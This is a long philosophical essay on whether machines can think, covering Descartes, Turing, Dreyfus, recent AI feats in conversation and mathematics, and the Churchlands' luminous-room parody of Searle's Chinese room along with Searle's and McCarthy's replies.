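The Wrights wrote in *The Century* that their flight was the first in which a machine carrying a man had raised itself into the air by its own power, gone forward on a level course without losing speed, and landed without being wrecked. Five local people watched. Flight is defined by performance, so a machine that visibly does all these things is flying, whatever its wings are made of.

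The Wright Flyer is an excellent precedent for people who define "mind" by behaviour, as flight is defined. People who separate understanding and experience from behaviour can accept that heavy machines fly without changing their view of machine minds.

With flight, it is also easy to tell simulation from duplication. A flight simulator can calculate the lift and drag on every part of an airliner, but it never leaves the ground. An aeroplane visibly does, though it flies differently from a bird. When a computer program gives intelligent answers, people who agree about every answer can still disagree about whether the program is more like the aeroplane or the simulator.

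## Conversation, chess and mathematics: the claim that no machine could do them

People have also denied that machines could perform particular mental tasks, such as holding a conversation, playing good chess or proving new theorems. These denials are closer to the question of machine minds than the claims about urea or aeroplanes, and they are easy to test.

### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes thought that the living body was a machine. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he compared the motion of the heart to that of a clock and believed that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one. He made an exception for people, and gave two tests that would expose a machine built to look and act like a person.

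One of Descartes's tests for telling a machine from a person was conversation. He wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt if someone touched it in a certain place, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

Descartes's other test was versatility. He argued that a machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from knowledge. He called reason "an universal instrument" that works on every occasion, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible" (which then meant impossible for all practical purposes) for a machine to have enough organs to act in all the situations of life as reason lets people act.

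Descartes was right that a machine could not hold a conversation if it needed a separate part for each occasion. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰ possible messages of 300 characters, or about 10⁴²⁹. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones probably outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a machine with a ready-made answer to each.

A machine does not need a separate part for each occasion. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, although there are about 10¹⁶ such pairs, because it follows a procedure that works for all of them. Turing (1950) explained that a digital computer with a suitable program can do more, imitating any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. The special arrangement that Descartes thought each action required can be a stored program, which is easy to change. Like Driesch,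 he drew a conclusion about all machines from the kinds he could picture. A defender of his view could still ask who would write a program for every situation in life.

### Turing on what machines will never do

In the same article, Turing discussed "arguments from various disabilities", in which people grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

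Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising without realising it. A person sees thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from a lack of storage, since until recently few machines could store even a thousand digits.

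If Turing's diagnosis is right, the denials were based on some observation but generalised from too few cases, like the chemists' belief that only living things could make organic compounds. However, Turing offered no evidence about how his critics had reached their opinions.

Turing also answered Ada Lovelace's 1843 description of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought this was a fair report of the evidence she had, but he denied that it held for all machines. Machines often surprised him, and he thought people who found this impossible were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that replied to any sixteen-figure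 number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

A critic could reply that a machine can be hard to predict without being original. Turing's remarks about learning answer Lovelace better. He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Although such a machine would be following orders to learn, nobody would have ordered the particular things it learned.

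Turing added that complaints about a machine's performance were often complaints about consciousness in disguise. If someone described how a machine could do a task, critics would find the method too "base" to count. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, a demand that no sonnet could meet through its quality alone.

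### Dreyfus on chess and everyday life

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The RAND Corporation later hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. According to Brey (2001), RAND published his report over their objections.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He said only that no existing program could play even amateur chess, though some later writers say he claimed that no computer could ever beat a ten-year-old.

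Dreyfus thought the difficulty came from the number of possibilities. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side means considering about 35¹⁰ sequences, or 2.8 million billion. Programmers used rules of thumb to cut the number down, but these could discard the winning move. Human players consider fewer than a hundred positions. They first notice something promising, such as an undefended rook, and then work through the possibilities. He argued that this noticing depends on a vague awareness of the whole board, and that a programmer cannot break this awareness down into explicit steps.

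Dreyfus concluded that there would always be games of chess that people could win and machines could not. But he called this "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle calculate every possibility. He thought everyday life posed a deeper problem. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races, but it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that nobody can list everything that might matter and that a machine checking each possibility in turn would never finish, and he quoted Descartes on reason as a universal instrument. He expected digital computers to make no headway with riddles or with translation that depends on context.

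His claim was narrower than "no machine could think". He accepted that the brain very probably obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle, though the calculation would take far too long. He also allowed that a machine of some other kind might one day do what people do.

In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine up to 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs like Deep Blue can safely ignore some moves. Once a program finds that a move allows a damaging reply, and it already has a better move available, it need not examine the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the 2.8 million billion sequences to about 105 million without changing the result. At Deep Blue's top speed, the search would then take half a second instead of five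 months.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, played more like the way Dreyfus thought people play. It learned by playing against itself and used a neural network to pick out promising moves. It beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Nobody had written rules telling it what to look for, but it still ran on digital computers.

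Dreyfus was right about much of the AI of his day. Researchers who tried to write down common sense as explicit rules made little progress, and in 2007 he said he had won and they had given up. But he mistakenly treated the limits of programs built from explicit steps as limits of digital computers in general.

### Forecasts by AI researchers

AI's supporters have a poor record of prediction too:

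| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes, an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from person | About 2000 | The first strong evidence came in 2025 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer would be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Most still are not |
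| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Dreyfus judged the forecast "totally discredited" by 1965 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved | Within a generation | Researchers were still far from solving it in the 1990s |

Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, began his forecast by recalling that three years earlier most people had thought such a program would not exist by 1960. His reasoning is close to the ambitious version of the argument from past failures, which infers that machines will succeed at the next task because sceptics were wrong about the last one. His forecast failed within three years.

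The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that nobody had proved that computers could not reach human intelligence. Dreyfus parodied this by having a fifteenth-century alchemist say the same about turning lead into gold. The parody works because the lack of an impossibility proof does not show that a method will succeed. But, as Dreyfus noted, scientists did eventually make gold from lead by changing the atomic nucleus. The alchemists had the wrong method for a possible task, and so did Simon with chess, although his prediction was only thirty years early.

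### Five minutes of conversation

For decades no program came close to passing Turing's test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize. By then researchers were building large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

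Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version of the test. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. Some models had instructions only to convince the interrogator that they were human, while others also had the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

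| System | Interrogators who took the machine for the person | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's 70 per cent standard overall, though not among the students alone. Turing's predicted date was about 25 years too early, and he badly underestimated the storage required, which he put at a billion binary digits. This version of Llama has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which need about 6,500 times as much storage at 16 binary digits each.

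The test was short and the interrogators were not experts. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that it is at most indirect evidence of intelligence. The models' persona instructions support this conclusion, since they included not pretending to have wide knowledge.

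Descartes's conversation test was easier in one respect, because it required relevant answers but not deception. Language models now give relevant answers to questions on almost any subject, so his claim that no machine could do this was false. His versatility test is harder to score, since it covers everything people do, including physical tasks that machines still do clumsily.

### Research mathematics

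Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A few years later, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that historians credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

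Progress since then was slow at first, then very fast. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a test of school arithmetic, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. The research group Epoch AI later built a much harder test called FrontierMath. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research problems that can take a specialist days or weeks. According to Newsinfo's *ИИ решает задачи, на которые учёные тратят месяцы* (2025), the best models solved about 2 per cent of such problems in autumn 2024, and the best model solved 6 of 48 in October 2025.

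A test like this needs answers that examiners can check, so a high score may show great skill without showing that a machine can discover anything. Solving an open problem is better evidence of discovery. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that a week later human mathematicians adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. Their use of it is strong evidence against the claim that machines never originate anything. The article also reports that Epoch has announced a second solution from its separate set of major unsolved questions.

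On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 open problems. The company had given its system about 4,000 problems, and only 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check their logic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 26 October it announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has not released the 1,147-page proof.

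Even machine-checked results need scrutiny. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with code to verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. Mathematicians will need years to sort through the new results. Even if a large share of them turned out to be wrong, the claim that no machine could do original mathematics would still be false.

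Not every forecast about machines and mathematics failed. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics within a century. According to The Decoder, he found it "not particularly pleasant" when a model solved, at its first attempt, problems he had spent considerable time on.

### Performance without understanding

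People who deny that a machine could ever perform some mental task now have a poor record. The record is somewhat lopsided, because one successful machine can refute such a denial but no number of failures can prove it. But sceptics chose conversation, chess and original thought because they seemed especially difficult, and machines have managed all three.

These failures do not weaken Searle's argument, because Searle grants that a machine could perform such tasks and denies only that it would understand what it was doing. A critic who accepts his argument need not be surprised by Jones and Bergen's results, since they show a machine doing roughly what Searle had assumed one could do.

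The results are more awkward for followers of Descartes. He treated the ability to converse as the mark of reason, which he thought people have and animals and machines lack. His followers must now either grant that some machines reason or stop using conversation as the mark. If they stop, they need another argument that animals lack reason, because Descartes relied heavily on the fact that magpies and parrots can utter words but cannot hold a conversation.

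## The luminous room: the Churchlands' parody of Searle

The successes of machines don't count against Searle's argument, but Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked it directly with a parody. In it, someone uses the same reasoning to argue that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle's article and theirs appeared together in January 1990, and each side had read the other's article.

### The Chinese room

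Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories, and Searle (1932–2025) published his thought experiment in 1980 in response to claims about these programs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the man in the original version receives a script, a story and some questions, much as Schank's program did.

Searle gave a simpler version of his Chinese room argument in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols by shape alone. One might be to take a certain squiggle from one basket and put it next to a different squiggle from another. People outside pass symbols in, and he follows the rules and passes other symbols back. He does not know that the incoming symbols are questions and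 that his own are answers. When someone asks for his favourite colour, he replies in perfect Chinese that it is blue. He passes Turing's test for understanding Chinese but understands none. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese just by running the same program, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

Searle's target was strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is enough by itself for having a mind. He did not object to researchers using computers to model minds, as others use them to model the weather. He also thought that machines can think, since people are biological machines, and he considered it an open question whether anyone could build a thinking machine from other materials. Hauser (1997) complains in *Searle's Chinese Box* that the argument therefore misses the ordinary claim that computers can think. The complaint is partly fair, since Searle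 had not ruled out that a computer might think because of something other than its program. But the defenders of classical AI did hold that the program was what mattered and the material was irrelevant.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and the baskets and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a good rejoinder by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be the man's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. So if anybody understands the questions, it is somebody else. The man's ignorance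 is therefore poor evidence that nobody understands, although it does not follow that somebody does.

### The two arguments side by side

In 1990 Searle set out his reasoning as three axioms and a conclusion. Churchland and Churchland copied the pattern line by line:

| | Searle on minds | The parody on light |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic) | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
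| Axiom 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics) | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough for it | Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are enough for it |
| Conclusion | Programs neither constitute minds nor are enough for them | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are enough for it |

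Syntax is the form and arrangement of symbols, and semantics is their meaning. To constitute something is to be what it is made of, as water molecules constitute ice.

The parody's conclusion is false, because light does consist of oscillating electric and magnetic fields. The Churchlands blamed the parody's third axiom, which might have seemed obvious to anyone who had played with magnets. They argued that finding Searle's third axiom obvious was no reason to believe it, but they did not claim that it was false.

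The Churchlands also accused Searle of begging the question. Classical AI was a bet that the right structure of symbols, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce what people have when they understand something. Axiom 3 simply denies this, and the Churchlands say it carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. The premises of any valid argument together contain its conclusion, so that alone is not a flaw. The charge holds only if someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept axiom 3. The Chinese room is supposed to supply that reason, so the charge is only as strong as the Churchlands' case against the thought experiment.

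*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) takes a position between the two. It takes the Chinese room to show that if the man does not understand Chinese, anyone who thinks the system does must explain how, and that their belief is in doubt until they do. The Churchlands could agree with that. This position gives up Searle's claim to have refuted strong AI but keeps the burden of proof where he put it.

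### Berkeley, Blake and Goethe

Churchland and Churchland introduced the parody with a short list of earlier impossibility claims that had failed. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could be enough for sound. The poets William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be enough for light. Even in the twentieth century, some people could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organised, could be enough for life.

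Berkeley, for example, argued in a dialogue of 1713 that if a real sound were a motion in the air, people might see or feel it but could never hear it. Physicists now identify sound with such motions. But Berkeley was thinking of sound as something heard, which complicates the example, and the Churchlands avoided this difficulty by writing of "objective sound".

Blake and Goethe are weaker examples than they look, because the theory they rejected as absurd was false in the form they knew. It was Newton's suggestion that light was a stream of tiny particles, and by the time Goethe died in 1832, experiments had persuaded most physicists that light was a wave. Physicists brought back particles of light in the twentieth century, but as something quite unlike Newton's. The poets had no good reason for rejecting his theory, and their case still shows that a sense of absurdity is a bad guide to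 optics, but it doesn't show that the theory was true.

### How bright is the luminous room?

The Churchlands asked readers to imagine an objector shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light was electromagnetic. The objector describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet or a charged ball up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays pitch-black. The objector concludes that moving forces around cannot by itself make light.

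Maxwell would first answer that the man is pumping too slowly. Visible light oscillates about 430 to 750 trillion times a second, so a man who pumps once a second is too slow by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵. Wavelength is speed divided by frequency, so his waves are 300,000 kilometres long, more than three quarters of the distance to the moon.

They are also extraordinarily weak. Suppose that he uses a ball with a charge of one microcoulomb, and moves it smoothly to 10 centimetres either side of the middle. Any accelerating charge gives off radiation, and in 1897 the physicist Joseph Larmor worked out how much:

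P = q²a² / (6πε₀c³)

Here P is the power in watts, q is the charge, a is the acceleration, c is the speed of light and ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electric forces. For a ball that swings f times a second and reaches a distance A either way, the average value of a² is:

½(2πf)⁴A² = ½ × (2π × 1)⁴ × (0.1)² ≈ 7.8

The bottom line of Larmor's formula comes to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so:

P ≈ (10⁻⁶)² × 7.8 / (4.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ watts

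At that rate, the man would have to pump for six and a half years to radiate the energy of a single photon of green light.

More power would not make the room look brighter. A radio mast may radiate 50,000 watts without glowing, because the pigments in the eye do not respond to such long waves. The man also could not produce visible light just by moving the ball faster, since a ball that covered 10 centimetres at the frequency of light would have to move about a million times faster than light. Visible light usually comes from electrons that shift over distances about the size of an atom, so he would have to shrink the motion as well as raise its frequency.

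Maxwell could also insist that the room is full of light, too feeble and too long in wavelength for anyone to see. The Churchlands thought he would be right, though people in the 1860s would have jeered at him. He is right if "light" covers every electromagnetic wave. But *Scientifically Induced Conceptual Change?* points out that scientists reserve the name for wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, and a textbook quoted there calls such categories partly arbitrary. Lighting engineers also measure luminance by how strongly the human eye responds, and on that scale the room has none. So Maxwell would do better to say that the man is making the same kind of thing as light, in a form that nobody can see.

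### What Maxwell could say

The Churchlands thought that neither answer would have convinced anybody in the 1860s, which left their Maxwell with three replies:

1. Axiom 3 is false, and assuming it begs the question, however plausible it seems.
2. The luminous room shows nothing of interest, one way or the other, about the nature of light.
3. Only research can settle the matter, by finding out whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does.

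The Churchlands recommended that defenders of classical AI give Searle the same replies. His room may seem to contain no meaning, but nobody yet knows enough about meaning to say that a system of rules could never produce it.

The real Maxwell had evidence that the Maxwell in the parody lacked. He had used other people's electrical measurements to calculate that electromagnetic waves should travel at about 311,000 kilometres a second, close to the 315,000 that the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Waving a magnet in a dark room did nothing to explain away this agreement. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz used electric sparks to make invisible electromagnetic waves and showed that they reflected, bent and interfered with one another as light does. Classical AI had no comparable evidence in 1990. Its supporters could point to programs that played chess and proved theorems,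 but Searle had already allowed for those.

### What the Churchlands thought about machines

Like Searle, the Churchlands denied that the room understands Chinese, and they expected more from machines built like brains than from classical AI. A brain handles millions of signals at once, almost a million of them from the eye alone, whereas a desktop computer of the time took in 8, 16 or 32. An artificial neural network works in a similar way, with many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. It learns by adjusting these strengths, and nobody has to give it rules for handling symbols. The Churchlands concluded that Searle's argument, even if sound, did not apply to such networks.

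Searle thought the Churchlands had missed the point, since one man can do step by step any calculation that many units can do together. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who know only English, each doing the work of one unit in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean.

The Churchlands answered that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the brain does. They added that the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 earths. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, and Searle's version used a person for every neuron and a child for every connection. If such a system were built and every pathway copied faithfully, the Churchlands thought it would be natural to assume that the gym could think.

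Searle was right on the narrow point about computation. Today's language models are neural networks running on digital chips. A clerk could do all their calculations with pencil and paper without understanding any more Chinese, so the argument applies to them if it applies to anything. The Churchlands' remark about the gym is also hard to reconcile with their verdict on the room. If 10¹⁴ people could think together without understanding what they were doing, one man's ignorance can't be the reason the room doesn't understand. The Churchlands would have to say that the room fails because it is organised in the wrong way, which is roughly what they did say. Dennett, replying to Searle in The New York Review of Books, counted them among the people still working on strong AI.

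The two sides came closer to agreeing on what an artificial mind would need. Searle's fourth axiom was that brains cause minds, and he inferred that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers equal to a brain's. The Churchlands replied that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots, and that demanding all of its powers would be like requiring a flying machine to lay eggs. Searle presumably meant only the powers that matter for having a mind, and experiments would have to establish which those are. As a small piece of evidence, the Churchlands cited two devices built by the engineer Carver Mead, an electronic retina modeled on a cat's and an electronic inner ear modeled on a barn owl's. Their outputs closely resembled those of the real organs, and the chips contained no brain chemicals, so brain chemicals were not necessary to produce those outputs.

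### Searle's reply

Searle began by saying that the Churchlands had mistaken what he denied. Strong AI, he said, holds that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running the right program. He said the Churchlands wrote as if strong AI held only that computers might turn out to think, and as if he rejected this on grounds of common sense.

He then argued that the comparison fails because light and symbols are too different. The electromagnetic account of light is entirely causal, so physicists could investigate what the waves did. Symbols as such have no physical powers. The same program can run on silicon chips or on old beer cans strung together with wires and driven by windmills, so the physics of these machines is not part of the program. There is therefore no reason to wait for research to discover physical powers in 0s and 1s, and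 mathematicians already know their abstract properties.

Searle put this as a dilemma. If "syntax" means something purely formal, it has no causal powers and is nothing like electromagnetism. If it means the physical operation of a particular computer, the comparison with electromagnetism makes sense but no longer helps strong AI. Searle's own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why one could not also give off consciousness, though he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But the hardware would then be producing the consciousness, and according to strong AI the hardware does not matter.

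Searle also rejected the charge of begging the question. He said he had hardly argued for axiom 3 because he took it to be a logical truth, which anyone can check by supposing the opposite and finding an inconsistency. He supposed that some undetected Chinese thinking was going on in the room. The man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman looking in notices that she can read them all as stock market predictions. The same symbols could then be about colours, chess or shares, and Searle held that there is no limit to the number of such readings, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

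Finally, Searle asked how anyone could have taken a simulation for the real thing. Nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, or drive a car on simulated petrol, and nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that model water molecules. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives similar weight to his 1980 remark that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Searle thought people make an exception for the mind because they imagine it as abstract and separate from the body. The Churchlands had compared him to people who could not believe what science was about to show, and he made a similar charge against strong AI. People had opposed Copernicus, Galileo and Darwin for treating humans as part of the natural order, and he called strong AI one of the last gasps of that resistance because it denied that the mind was essentially biological.

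### McCarthy's challenge

The passage about chess and shares annoyed John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he pointed out that Searle had unintentionally made a testable claim. Codebreakers do not keep finding several solutions to the same coded message, as they would if a Chinese text could be read equally well as a conversation or as a stock-market forecast.

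Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the English alphabet with another. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed how to estimate the length at which such a message has only one sensible solution:

length needed = information needed to specify the key ÷ redundant information per letter

There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble 26 letters, and picking out one of them takes about 88 bits of information. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but McCarthy estimated that written English carries only about one bit per letter because so much of it is predictable. The other 3.7 bits are redundant, so identifying the right scramble takes about 88 ÷ 3.7, or 24, letters. McCarthy put the figure at about 20, and guessed that Chinese would need a few hundred characters at most.

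He explained why the alternative readings fail. Someone who reads the character for "dog" as IBM must read it as IBM every time, and each new sentence restricts what the other characters can mean. One can always invent a language in which the conversation is a stock-market forecast, but the description of that language would be about as long as the conversation and would grow with it. He challenged Searle to try this with a page from a Chinese novel.

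Searle is right that a small system can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the winning sets are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals. A program that plays this game therefore also plays noughts and crosses, and nothing in the program determines which of the two it is playing. McCarthy is right that the range of possible interpretations shrinks quickly as the text gets longer and more varied, so Searle's "no limit" holds only if he allows absurdly complicated ones.

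But symbols can have a single sensible reading without the system that handles them understanding it. Scholars may agree on the only way to read a clay tablet, though the clay doesn't understand what is written on it. McCarthy saw this, and he imagined a scientist who could inspect a machine's memory and account for most of its behaviour by assigning it beliefs and goals. He thought a very different assignment that worked as well would be about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He called it optional to say that the machine "really" has those beliefs, and added that people have no better basis for assigning beliefs to each other. Searle would answer that each person knows at least one case, their own, from the inside.

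McCarthy told the Churchlands that they were wrong about the lack of progress in conventional AI because they read other philosophers instead of the scientific literature. Against Searle, he offered his own precedent, claiming that only forty years before the discovery of spectroscopy, Kant had said nobody would ever know the chemistry of the sun. He seems to have confused Kant with Auguste Comte, whose famous remark, made in 1835, was about the stars.

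### Does a running program escape the dilemma?

Searle may not have noticed how much he conceded when he wrote that axiom 3 is, at one level, true by definition, because "formal" elements are the ones with no meaning of their own. If so, nobody can object to axiom 3, but the argument then depends entirely on axiom 1, and so on whether a working computer contains only formal elements in that sense.

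Many of his critics think that it does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program on a shelf does nothing, whereas a running computer is an enormously complicated electrical machine whose states cause one another. Chalmers made the point with a parody of his own. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This is a better parody than the luminous room in one respect, because its version of axiom 3 is true. No arrangement of words is enough for crumbliness. The mistake is to go from what a recipe lacks to what a cook lacks. (A cook also needs flour and butter, which is roughly what Searle would say.)

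Searle's dilemma therefore considers the abstract program and the physics of one machine, but leaves out the pattern of cause and effect that a program sets up in any machine that runs it. This pattern is physical, since electricity or some other force has to drive it, but machines made of different materials can share it. Searle granted that symbols in a running machine have the power to cause the next step. Defenders of strong AI can reply that this is the only power they need. Searle may still be right that it is not enough, but the dilemma doesn't show it.

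Searle later denied that there was any such pattern in the computer itself. In the 1990s he argued that computation exists only relative to an observer, so that with enough ingenuity someone could treat the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes a 2002 passage in which he said that nothing counts as a symbol unless it has some meaning. If he is right, a computer contains nothing that science could identify as meaning, and the comparison with light fails. Critics answer that a wall is not a computer. If someone presses 7 instead of 5 on a calculator, the total changes as the rules of arithmetic require, but nothing ensures that the wall's molecules would have moved in the right way if someone had typed a different letter in the supposed word processor.

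His examples of digestion and ping-pong balls rightly show that a model does not acquire every property of what it models. But artificial hearts are not simulations in this sense, because they pump real blood. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of a thing is also an instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. This condition holds for addition but not for digestion, and whether it holds for understanding remains open.

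### What would correspond to frequency?

The luminous room is dark because the magnet moves too slowly. For us to learn anything about the Chinese room from the comparison, some quantity in that room should also be far too low.

Speed is the obvious candidate. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Searle had slowed the computation down until people no longer recognised it as understanding, and the slowness is hard to grasp. The version of Llama in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and it does about two calculations with each, a multiplication and an addition, for every piece of a word that it writes. A man who did one calculation a second would need about 26,000 years to produce the first piece. A fast computer produces dozens of pieces a second, so the man is more than 10¹³ times slower, which is not far from the figure for the magnet.

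Churchland and Churchland reported Searle's answer that a slow thinker is still a thinker. The philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees with Searle about speed, though he does not support the Chinese room argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett disagrees because an animal that cannot work things out before its surroundings change is not intelligent in practice. Dennett's point seems right about intelligence but not about understanding. If people met creatures that thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would not conclude that humans had never understood their own language.

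If the room's problem is its slowness, the comparison also proves more than the Churchlands want. Slow electromagnetic waves are still electromagnetic waves, so a slow room would still have some faint or stretched-out understanding of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply believe this, but the Churchlands deny it. Searle called their parody a variant of the systems reply, and on this reading he was right.

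The Churchlands' own view suggests that organisation matters instead. On that account, the Chinese room lacks understanding because it has the wrong structure, and a faster clerk with the same rule book would not help. But physicists know why frequency matters, because the theory that identifies light with electromagnetic waves also predicts which waves the eye can't see. Nobody has a theory of understanding that specifies which kind of organisation produces it and explains why people fail to notice it in the room. Until somebody does, the parody is a warning against Searle's confidence, but it gives no reason to think that there is understanding in the room.

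The two thought experiments also rely on different kinds of evidence. The man in the luminous room relies on his eyes, which detect only a narrow range of electromagnetic waves, whereas the man in the Chinese room reports on his own understanding, and people usually know whether they understand a sentence. This makes Searle's case stronger, but only if the man is the right person to ask, which Cole disputes.

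### "The Rediscovery of Light"

Paul Churchland later used light against another of Searle's claims. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that brains cause conscious states but that nobody can reduce these states to the firing of neurons, because they are subjective and neurons are not. Churchland reviewed the book for the *London Review of Books* in 1994. He wrote that the argument usually holds that John knows his mental states by introspection but does not know his brain states that way, so the two must be different. By the same reasoning, if John knows that aspirin relieves pain but does not know that acetylsalicylic acid does, the two must be different substances, when in fact they are the same.

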